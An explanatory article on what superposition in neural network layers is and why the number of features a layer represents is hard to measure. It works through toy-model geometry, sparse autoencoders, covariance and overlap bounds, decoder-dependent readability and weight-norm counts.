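# Measuring superposition in neural networks whose features are unknown

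## What is superposition, and what should a measure of it report?

A neural network layer exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. If features outnumber neurons, nobody can list a layer's features by inspecting its neurons one at a time, and the number of features is unknown.

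A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations. If the list has m entries, every input lands at a point in an m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". Most work on superposition assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space, and that the activations lie further along that direction the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words: subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". With n features of strengths x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activations are the sum

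h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from feature strengths to activations is linear.

A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If n is no larger than m, every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others, and the dot product of h with that direction gives the feature's strength exactly. If n is larger than m, some directions must overlap, and the dot product for one feature includes contributions from others. This error is called interference. It is tolerable for two reasons. First, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m, so the overlaps can be small. Second, most features are sparse, meaning that they are inactive on most inputs (very few sentences are about Martin Luther King), and an inactive feature causes no interference.

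### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report mostly from the AI company Anthropic, built a network small enough to show all this directly. Its input is simply a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and the network then tries to rebuild the list:

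x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each direction, b adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ. The diagonal of WᵀW holds the squared length of each direction, and every other entry holds the dot product of two different directions.

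Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the data. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a simplified loss for the linear case:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, while the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the gain from an extra feature never outweighs the interference. The ReLU changes this balance by removing some of the interference. When a single feature is active at full strength, the interference term becomes ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)², so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative b does the same for small positive overlaps.

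The number of features a trained network stores, and how it arranges them, depend on sparsity. In an example from "Toy Models of Superposition", a network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features are dense, it stores only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

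### A pentagon and a triangle, worked by hand

Five features can be represented by directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for directions two steps apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving two false readings of 0.309.

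A negative bias can remove those false readings too. If the decoder multiplies each dot product by 1.447 and subtracts 0.447 before the ReLU, the false readings become zero and the true one is exactly 1. However, a feature at half strength then gives a reading of 0.276 instead of 0.5. The trained pentagons in Elhage and colleagues use a milder version of this method, with a slight negative bias and direction lengths that differ from 1 to compensate.

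The problem is worse when features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The activations are identical to those of feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is off 90% of the time, two or more of the five are active together on about 8% of inputs. At 95% sparsity, this falls to about 2%.

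*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a cleaner case with three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. The overlap between any two is −½. If one feature is active at strength t, the dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU returns t, 0 and 0. The feature is recovered exactly at every strength without a bias, even though three features share two dimensions. But if all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, the same as for an input with no features.

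When two features are equally active, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU decoder outputs each active feature at half its true strength. A decoder designed for inputs where at least one of the three features is off would recover both strengths exactly, so whether a feature can be read accurately depends on the method.

Both shapes also appear in larger trained toy models, along with tetrahedra and square antiprisms. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was almost too elegant, and suspected that some of it is specific to their model.

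### Mixed neurons are something else

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with each feature lying along one neuron's axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron responds to both features with weight 0.707, and the other responds with 0.707 to one and −0.707 to the other. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original. In the toy model, such a rotation doesn't change the output, because WᵀW stays the same.

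Most neuron layers apply an activation function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, but many processes can still mix them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an online research note, describes a small network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network uses (x + y) and (x − y) to compute the product, so each neuron appears to mix x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions. Features that occur together may also share a neuron, and training can settle on a solution that works well but leaves features mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the layer has room for every feature, but several still end up on one neuron because random initial weights pushed them there and the training penalty kept them there.

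Mixed neurons are common. The research note cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. The note attributes a substantial part of the mixing to superposition and offers no confirmed example of the alternatives in a real network. But a count of mixed neurons would give the rotated pair the highest possible score for superposition, even though the pair has no superposition. The difference also matters in practice, because a suitable rotation can separate features that merely sit at an angle to the neurons, but no rotation can give each of n features its own axis when only m axes exist.

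A sound definition of superposition therefore cannot refer to neurons. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a set of features to be in superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to within a stated error. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Five features that all share one direction fail the recovery condition, because the activations contain only their sum. Two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions can meet both conditions, so showing that features outnumber dimensions also requires counting the features.

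### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model anyone can look up W. In a trained language model the directions are unknown, and most attempts to estimate them use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the network under study. It has two parts:

z = ReLU(Uh + a), then ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder, on the left, turns the m activations into K numbers called latents, with K usually much larger than m. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent by a column of D, its decoder direction, and adds the results up to rebuild the activations. The terms a and c are constant offsets. (The names can confuse. SAE's *encoder* does the job that the *decoder* does in the toy model, since both go from activations to features.)

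Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, which in the simplest version is a constant times the sum of the latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the reconstruction error rules out sparse codes that lose the original activations, while the penalty rules out codes that use many small latents on every example. The average number of latents active on one input is the SAE's L0. Some designs fix this number by keeping only the largest few latents for each input.

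Ideally, each decoder direction matches the direction of one feature, and each latent is active when that feature is. Nothing in the training objective guarantees this. The researcher picks the dictionary size, K, before training, so K is not an estimate of n. The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong answer. Suppose that an SAE already has the five correct directions of the pentagon, and that features 1 and 3 are on together at full strength. The SAE can rebuild the activations perfectly either with the latents for features 1 and 3 at strength 1, or with the latent for feature 2 alone at 0.618. The second description is false, but its penalty is less than a third as large.

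### Four things that "amount of superposition" can mean

**Features per dimension.** For the pentagon this is 5/2, or 2.5; for the triangle it is 1.5. The number on top has to be the features that the layer represents, which may be fewer than the features in the data. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy models with n = 10,000 statistically identical features, 50 of them active on an average input. In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and one whose directions had shrunk almost to nothing. As the layer widened, more features moved into the represented group until all of them were in it. At every width the represented features outnumbered the dimensions. So the ratio n/m describes the task that the network faces, and only the represented features per dimension describe what the network did with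 it. (Formulas based on the lengths of the directions try to capture this number.)

**Total overlap** is the sum of the squared overlaps over every ordered pair of different features. In the pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two features, which gives 1.5 per feature and 7.5 in all. Shi and colleagues give the lower limit for directions of length 1 as n(n − m)/m, which is also 7.5 for n = 5 and m = 2, so the pentagon has the smallest total overlap possible for five such directions in a plane.

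Different arrangements of features can have the same total overlap. For example, we can add two perpendicular directions to the three at 120 degrees, with one of the new directions identical to one of the three. The total is again 7.5, and there are again 2.5 features per dimension. But two of the five features now share a direction, so no decoder can tell which of them is active. Total overlap is a sum of squares, so it doesn't show how the overlap is distributed among pairs of features, and that distribution determines which features can be recovered.

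Overlap is also not always harmful. Prieto and colleagues trained a toy model to store which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. For words that occur together, the model often learned directions that help each other. For example, the presence of "December" contributes to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas". A large total can therefore come from either a layer that makes good use of correlations in its data or one that suffers from interference.

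**Features that can be read back.** Here a feature counts only if a decoder recovers it to a chosen accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The count depends on the decoder. Suppose the pentagon's features are either on or off, independently, and each is on 5% of the time. The ReLU decoder described earlier (multiply by 1.447, subtract 0.447) explains about 87% of each feature's variance. The best possible linear decoder explains 40%, and making the features sparser does not raise that figure. With a threshold of 80%, the same layer on the same data has five readable features under the ReLU decoder and none under the linear one. Dividing this kind of count by m gives what Shi and colleagues call the packing degree.

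**Reconstruction gained over the best orthogonal code.** An orthogonal code gives some features perpendicular directions and drops the others. With five equally important, independent features in two dimensions, the best orthogonal code stores two exactly and uses the average for the other three. The gain from superposition is how much lower the overlapping code's reconstruction error is. When each feature is on 5% of the time, the orthogonal code has a total squared error of 0.14, and the pentagon with its ReLU decoder has 0.03. With the best linear decoder, the pentagon's error is also 0.14, so overlap gains nothing.

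If the features are on half the time, coincidences are the rule and the same ReLU decoder does far worse than the orthogonal code. (One tuned to such busy data would lose less. Shi and colleagues define the gain with the best decoder of a given type on each side, where the figures here compare particular ones.)

| The pentagon, read under different conditions | Features per dimension | Total overlap | Variance explained, per feature | Total error | Error of best orthogonal code |
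| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features on 5% of the time, ReLU decoder | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Features on 5% of the time, best linear decoder | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Features on 50% of the time, same ReLU decoder | 2.5 | 7.5 | below 0 | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Features per dimension and total overlap are the same in every row of the table because they depend only on the directions. The other columns change with the data and the decoder, and the reconstruction gain changes sign. Researchers who report an amount of superposition should therefore state which quantity they are estimating. For readable features or reconstruction gain, they should also give the decoder, the data and the accuracy required.

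## Why is it hard to count features that nobody has listed?

Researchers who study a trained network can record its activations, but they have no list of its features. Suppose that they record the activations on N inputs and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix H with m rows. If features are directions with varying strengths, then

H = WX,

where the n columns of W are the feature directions and X lists the strength of each feature on each input. The researchers can see H, but they don't know W, X or n.

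### Many lists of features fit the same activations

For any invertible n × n matrix B, (WB)(B⁻¹X) = WX, so replacing W with WB and X with B⁻¹X leaves the product unchanged. Every choice of B gives a different list of directions and strengths that fits the activations perfectly. For example, two features might lie along the axes of a plane, with strengths x₁ and x₂. Two diagonal directions with strengths (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 fit just as well.

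We can use sparsity to choose between the two descriptions. If each of the two features is active on 5% of inputs, the description along the axes uses an average of 0.10 nonzero strengths per input. The description along the diagonals uses an average of 0.195, because both strengths are almost always nonzero when either feature is active. A search for the description with the fewest nonzero strengths therefore finds the axes.

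Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and under some conditions they can prove that the answer is unique. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a factorisation essentially unique if every alternative differs only in the order and scale of the directions. Scale is arbitrary because doubling a direction and halving its strengths changes nothing, but neither order nor scale affects the count. The paper cites earlier results for strengths drawn at random in specified ways. If the number of directions active on each sample is at most of order √n, roughly n log n samples are enough to recover all n directions. For n = 2,000, ignoring constant factors, that means at most about 45 active features per sample and about 15,000 samples, which a language model produces from a few dozen pages of text.

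The word "complete" in the paper's title means that the directions are linearly independent, and m dimensions can hold at most m such directions. *BLISS* (2026), a paper on identifying linear systems with sparse inputs, reviews later uniqueness results with the same restriction. These theorems therefore apply only to layers with no more features than dimensions.

We can sometimes count features by inspection even when they outnumber the dimensions. If each of the pentagon's five features is independently active on 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs activate exactly one feature and about 2% activate more than one. On a plot of the activations, most of the nonzero points therefore lie on five rays from the origin, which are easy to count. This works only because the features mostly appear alone. If 20 of 16,000 features are active on every input, there are more than 10⁶⁵ possible combinations,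 and no dataset could contain enough examples of each to reveal the directions by inspection.

Even when the directions are known, the strengths may not be unique. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by letting the triangle's three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third of the maximum red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three may be present, only one combination fits each point, so the answer is dark red and salmon is excluded. Assuming sparsity makes the answer unique by excluding other combinations, so the answer is right only if those combinations don't occur.

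Sparsity can also favour a list with the wrong number of features. For example, a layer might represent pictures of a single coloured shape by adding one of ten shape directions to one of ten colour directions. A list of those 20 features fits the activations exactly, with two active per picture, but so does a list of 100 features such as "red square" and "blue circle", with only one active per picture. The longer list is sparser, so a sparsity penalty can reward an SAE for merging two properties into one latent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

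If features vary independently, the list of 20 is the better choice, since any shape can go with any colour, while "red square" excludes the other 99 combinations. But independence is doubtful for real data. Even in the list of 20, the ten colours exclude one another, and in text many words tend to occur together. If two features always appear together in fixed proportion, the activations contain only one combined direction, and no amount of data can separate the two.

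Some recovery results do cover cases with more directions than dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a method that recovers such directions for a certain class of functions, provided that the algorithm can choose the inputs and observe the function's output. An SAE usually has to work with whatever activations the data produce. A modified SAE also has a recovery guarantee under a specific model of how activations arise. But according to one analysis, the optimum of the standard SAE objective matches the true directions only when the features are extremely sparse. To apply any of these theorems to a trained network, a researcher has to show that the network meets the theorem's assumptions, which is difficult without already knowing the features.

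### Covariance cannot show more than m features

Counting the independent ways in which a layer's activations vary gives at most m, the number of coordinates in the activations, even if the layer represents more features than that. The usual tool for this count is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix has m rows and m columns, so it has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. Principal component analysis uses the matrix's eigenvectors as its directions, so it too can return at most m.

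The same limit applies to two common summaries of the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ. The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. Neither can exceed m, and both equal m only when all the eigenvalues are equal. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) notes that these quantities measure the number of significant dimensions in a representation and don't directly give the number of features per neuron.

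If the pentagon's five features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is 2.5 times the identity matrix. Two perpendicular features with variance 2.5 each give the same matrix. Both summaries equal 2 in either case, so they can't distinguish a layer with five features from a layer with two.

The participation ratio can undercount features even without superposition, because it mostly reflects how unequal their variances are. Three perpendicular features with variances of 100, 1 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.04, although a decoder can read all three perfectly.

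The five rays are visible in the plot of the pentagon's activations because a plot shows the whole distribution, whereas covariance uses only averages of products of pairs of coordinates. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, uses more of the distribution, but Shi and colleagues note that its conventional form also returns at most m directions. To find more than m, a method has to start with more than m candidates, as an SAE with K > m does. However, the researcher chooses K, so it is not a count of the features.

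### Geometry gives no usable ceiling

If only so many directions could fit into m dimensions, that number would at least put a limit on n. Perpendicular directions have such a limit, but directions that may overlap slightly have a far weaker one. The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among n directions of length 1:

largest overlap ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

For m = 2,048, the bound is 0.0156 for 4,096 directions and 0.0221 for both a million and a trillion. Once n is much larger than m, the bound is almost exactly 1/√m and no longer depends on n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a set of directions reaches the bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount.

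Randomly chosen directions are a more realistic comparison, and their overlaps do depend on n. In m dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m. The chance that its size exceeds t is roughly e^(−mt²/2). For a given direction, the largest of its n − 1 overlaps will be near the value of t at which about one overlap is expected to exceed it, so n × e^(−mt²/2) ≈ 1. Solving for t gives

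mean largest overlap ≈ √(2 ln n / m).

The overlap grows extremely slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of n. A more exact calculation gives a mean largest overlap of about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. For ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it gives about 0.083, so these directions would interfere less, pair by pair, than the 16,000. Ten trillion is roughly one feature for every word or word fragment in the training text of a large language model.

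This is good news for a network that needs to store many features, but bad news for anyone who hopes to infer n from overlaps. The inverted formula is

n ≈ e^(mt²/2).

At m = 2,048, an overlap of 0.14 implies about 520 million directions and an overlap of 0.15 implies about 10 billion, so a difference of 0.01 multiplies the estimate by about 20. The formula's own approximation error is enough to make the estimate badly wrong. For the 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, putting the more exact overlap of 0.149 into the inverted formula gives only about 5,000 directions.

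Estimating the number of features from their overlaps is also circular, because measuring the overlaps requires knowing the directions. Suppose a layer with m = 2,048 has ten billion randomly placed features, and a researcher has found a random tenth of them. The formula gives a mean largest overlap of 0.142 for the features found and 0.150 for the full set, a small difference given that nine billion features are missing. Trained networks also may not place directions at random. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words that occur together often had overlapping directions, which raises the overlap without adding features.

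Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee that a decoder can recover many features at once, so requiring recovery might give a tighter limit on their number. Suppose that at most k of n features are active on any input. Shi and colleagues report that, if the directions are suitably arranged, a decoder that searches for the sparsest feature strengths consistent with the activations can succeed at a width m of about c × k × ln(n/k), where c is a constant. A single linear map that has to handle every such input needs a width that grows nearly as k², but still only logarithmically with n. For the sparse search, the number of features that fit is n ≈ k × e^(m/(ck)). Halving c squares n/k, so even modest uncertainty about the decoder's efficiency makes the count extremely uncertain.

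Limited numerical precision doesn't narrow the count much either. If each of 2,048 coordinates can take 65,536 distinguishable values, the activations can carry up to 32,768 bits. Specifying which 100 of ten trillion features are active takes only about 3,800 bits, and recording the strength of each active feature with eight bits takes another 800.

### Overlaps depend on the coordinates

So far the overlaps themselves have been treated as facts about the network, but they depend on how the network's weights happen to express its computation. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix V. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives a one-line argument that uses an invertible m × m matrix A. Replace h with Ah and V with VA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

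(VA⁻¹)(Ah) = Vh,

so the network's output is the same for every input. However, each feature direction wᵢ has become Awᵢ, and its overlap with another direction has changed from wᵢᵀwⱼ to wᵢᵀAᵀAwⱼ. These are equal for every pair of vectors only if A is a rotation or reflection.

If A stretches the plane of the pentagon by a factor of two along the direction of feature 1, and we then rescale all the directions to length 1, the overlap between features 1 and 2 rises from 0.309 to 0.545, and the overlap between features 2 and 3 falls from 0.309 to −0.226. The total overlap rises from 7.5 to about 9.0, even though there are still five features and the next layer receives the same information.

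Cain tested the effect on two small trained networks by changing the activations and adjusting the final classifier to compensate. For a network trained on handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the activations for two images changed by 0.133 on average. For a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the average change was 0.050. In both networks, about one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. These measurements compare activations for different inputs rather than feature directions, but the algebra is the same.

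The argument requires the next step to be linear. If an activation function such as a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, most changes of coordinates would alter the output. Where the argument applies, changing coordinates preserves the number of distinct directions, because an invertible matrix can't merge two directions or create a new one. If n > m, some directions must also overlap in any coordinates, but what the network computes doesn't determine how much they overlap.

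Researchers can agree on a convention for choosing A, such as whitening, which Cain discusses. Whitening chooses A so that the transformed coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitened overlaps are comparable between two versions of the same network that differ only by a change of coordinates, provided that both use the same data. However, a different collection of text or images can give different overlaps for the same weights. Another drawback is that whitening makes the participation ratio and effective rank both equal m for any layer whose activations vary in all m dimensions.

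### The count depends on the decoder

Even with the right directions in the right coordinates, the number of readable features depends on the decoder, as it did for the pentagon. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which two features share one dimension. Each is either on or off, independently, and is on with probability p. The two directions are +1 and −1, so the single activation is

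h = x₁ − x₂.

A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both estimates are correct unless both features are on, in which case h is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 − p/(1 − p) for each feature, where p is the fraction of the time it is on. This is 0.75 for features that are on 20% of the time, 0.95 at 5% and 0.99 at 1%. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 at every p, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature.

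Linear decoders have the same problem in larger layers. For n uncorrelated features with equal variance in a layer of m dimensions, Shi and colleagues show that any linear decoder has a total squared error of at least (n − m) times the variance of one feature. The average R² therefore can't exceed m/n. This explains both the ½ in one dimension and the pentagon's 40%. If a researcher requires an R² of at least 0.9 for every feature, a linear decoder can read at most m/0.9 uncorrelated features, or about 1.11 per dimension, however many the layer represents. A higher count would require correlated features or a nonlinear decoder.

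That limit may seem to contradict the earlier result that a single linear map can read far more than m features when few are active at once. The two results measure accuracy differently. Take an on/off feature that is on for one input in a thousand, and a linear readout whose error is typically 0.1 and never more than 0.2. Anyone who counts the feature as present when the readout exceeds 0.5 will be right every time. But the feature's variance is only about 0.001, while the readout's mean squared error is about 0.01. By the R² standard, the same readout is worse than always guessing the average. (Comparing the readout with 0.5 is itself a nonlinear step, although people often describe the whole procedure as a linear probe.)

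The *packing degree* of Shi and colleagues depends on a chosen tolerance ε and a chosen class of decoders, such as all linear decoders. A set of features qualifies if it meets both conditions for superposition, overlap and recovery, with a decoder from that class and an R² of at least 1 − ε for every feature. Then

packing degree = (number of features in the largest qualifying set) / m.

With ε = 0.1, the two features in one dimension have a packing degree of 2 if the decoder may use a ReLU and each feature is on at most 9% of the time. The packing degree is 0 with linear decoders, because no set qualifies. A layer with m perpendicular features also scores 0 rather than 1, because none of them overlap. A value above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

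One proposal for choosing a class of decoders is to allow only operations that the network itself could perform in one step, such as a linear map followed by a ReLU. A decoder that runs a long search for the sparsest explanation might recover features that the network cannot use. Shi and colleagues trace this argument to work on SAEs and note that its proponents did not test it. However, a network can process a feature over several layers, and it may use a feature without ever recovering its exact strength.

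Even with a restricted decoder, a researcher can still count features that the network never uses. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make the combination "A and B" readable for every pair of sparse on/off inputs, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 such pairs, so a researcher who listed them all could find a very large number of readable features in a network that had learned nothing. To show that a trained network uses a feature, the researcher would have to change the feature's strength and measure the effect on the output.

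The survey by Shi and colleagues, from September 2026, also reviews fifty open questions from the 2022 toy-model report and a 2025 research agenda. One of the 2022 questions was whether a test could certify, from activations alone, that a layer holds more features than dimensions. The survey labels this question "reformulated" because the answer depends on a list of features, a tolerance and a class of decoders. It gives the same label to the question of how many features a model has. It considers it an open question whether superposition truly describes trained models or is only a useful way of thinking about them, because nobody has reported a packing degree for any of the trained networks the survey covers.

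In principle, a researcher could make the measurement by choosing a layer, a dataset, a tolerance and a class of decoders, listing more than m features, and trying to read them all. But most existing lists are too short or too uncertain. Shi and colleagues point to a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues tested language models for more than a hundred properties, such as whether a text is in French. Gurnee's team found signs of superposition in early layers but didn't try to show that there were more features than neurons. Networks trained on board games offer a better starting point, because the rules and the board position supply at least a partial list of relevant properties.

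Showing that the packing degree is above 1 would be much easier than showing that it isn't, because it takes only one decoder that reads more than m overlapping features. To show that the packing degree is 1 or less for the listed features, a researcher would need to prove that no decoder in the class can do better. Failing to train a better decoder doesn't prove that none exists. Even with such a proof, the layer might represent many more features that the researcher hadn't thought to list.

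## How much can weight norms reveal?

In the toy model, the length of a feature's column in W shows whether the network has learned that feature. If feature i alone is active, at strength x, the network's output for it is ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ). If the bias is small, this output is close to x only when the squared length ‖wᵢ‖² is close to 1. If the network hasn't learned a feature, the length of that feature's column is close to zero. The sum of the squared column lengths is therefore a rough count of the learned features. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries of W, called the squared Frobenius norm and written ‖W‖².

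### Counting columns by their length

Elhage and colleagues used this count on networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They divided the number of dimensions by it to get the dimensions per feature,

D* = m/‖W‖²,

and plotted D* against sparsity. The curve has two flat stretches, at 1 and at ½. At ½, ‖W‖² is 60, and the network stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs, meaning pairs that point in opposite directions. Each pair takes up one dimension. Networks settle on this arrangement over a wide range of sparsities.

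At the other flat stretch, ‖W‖² is 30 because the network uses 30 dimensions. It may not have learned 30 individual features and ignored the other 370. When equally important features are all dense, the network can do equally well with any 30-dimensional slice of the 400-dimensional input, including slices made of mixtures of features. WᵀW is then a projection matrix, and the squared lengths of W's columns add up to 30. Their average is 30/400 = 0.075, and no column needs to have a length near 1. Elhage and colleagues consider it convenient that the total behaves sensibly even when individual features have no special status.

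Guo and colleagues count columns with a participation ratio instead:

r = (Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖⁴.

If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, r is exactly k, whatever that length is. Unlike the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues, r can exceed m, because it sums over columns. For 400 equally short columns, r is 400, while the Frobenius count is 30. Unequal lengths reduce r. For example, two columns with squared lengths of 1 and 4 give r = 25/17, or about 1.5.

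A cruder option is to count the columns longer than some cut-off. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, did this in toy models with 1,000 features and m dimensions, where m ranged from 10 to 100. They varied the strength of weight decay, a term in the training rule that normally shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, the number of columns longer than ½ was close to m. With negative weight decay, nearly all 1,000 columns were longer than ½. The number longer than 1 was then roughly m²/2, or about 760 for 39 dimensions.

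However, the negative setting in these experiments pulls every column towards length 1, whether or not the column helps the network rebuild its input, so a high count partly reflects the training rule. The columns that stayed shorter than 1 also overlapped more with other columns, so a length above ½ doesn't guarantee that a decoder can read the feature well.

The relation between column length and feature frequency also varies with the training set-up. In Liu and colleagues' networks with negative weight decay, frequent features were more likely to have columns longer than 1. Guo and colleagues used a different set-up and found that, among represented features, the more frequent ones had shorter columns. They explain that frequent features get more room and so are subject to less interference, which makes the combination of long columns and negative biases that filters out interference less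 necessary.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The Frobenius count is a total, so it doesn't show which features share dimensions with which. Elhage and colleagues therefore also define a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all columns, including feature i's own, onto the direction of feature i. If no other column overlaps with feature i, the numerator and denominator are equal and Dᵢ is 1. For a feature in an antipodal pair, Dᵢ is 1/(1 + 1), or ½. For the pentagon with directions of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so Dᵢ is 0.4.

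In the trained networks, the values of Dᵢ cluster at a few fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms. Each fraction is the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by its number of features. Individual values can show structure that is lost in an average. For example, five features in three dimensions average ⅗ each, but Elhage and colleagues saw values of ⅔ and ½ where they might have expected ⅗. A triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it would produce these two values.

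Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, arrived at the same quantity and named it capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

As Shi and colleagues point out, multiplying the numerator and denominator of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ. Scherlis and colleagues also interpret Cᵢ as a squared correlation. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the share of feature i's variance that we can explain by rescaling the dot product of the activations with wᵢ. The pentagon's 0.4 is therefore the same 40% that the best linear decoder explained earlier.

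This interpretation implies that the Dᵢ can't add up to more than m. No linear decoder can explain more than m/n of the variance per feature on average, or m summed over n features, and the dot products with the wᵢ form one such decoder. In two dimensions, the total is at most 2 whether there are five features or five million, so we can't infer the number of features from it.

Individual values of Dᵢ give the number of features only under extra assumptions. If every represented feature has the same Dᵢ and the values sum to m, the number of features is m/Dᵢ, which for the pentagon is 2/0.4 = 5. But calculating Dᵢ requires the matrix W, and anyone who has W can count its columns.

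Scherlis and colleagues treat the limit of m as a budget that training divides among features. They work this out for a network that has to compute Σᵢvᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, k, a measure of how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values. It is high for sparse features. If k is above 3, the best allocation has a threshold λ:

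- a feature with vᵢ above λ gets a whole dimension;
- a feature with vᵢ below 2λ/(k − 1) gets nothing;
- a feature in between shares.

If a feature is nonzero on 5% of inputs and its nonzero values are all plus or minus the same number, k is 20. Features whose importance differs by a factor of up to 9.5 can then share dimensions. The best allocation always uses the full amount available, so the total is m regardless of how many features receive a share.

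The same model also shows how much the Frobenius count depends on the original toy model. In the network of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature with its own dimension has a column whose squared length is vᵢ, because the network has to reproduce vᵢxᵢ² rather than xᵢ. Three such features with importances of 1, 2 and 5 give ‖W‖² = 8.

### Rescaling the weights

The pentagon has ‖W‖² = 5, which gives an estimate of 2.5 features per dimension. If we double all its weights, ‖W‖² becomes 20 and the estimate rises to 10 features per dimension, although the pentagon still has five features in two dimensions.

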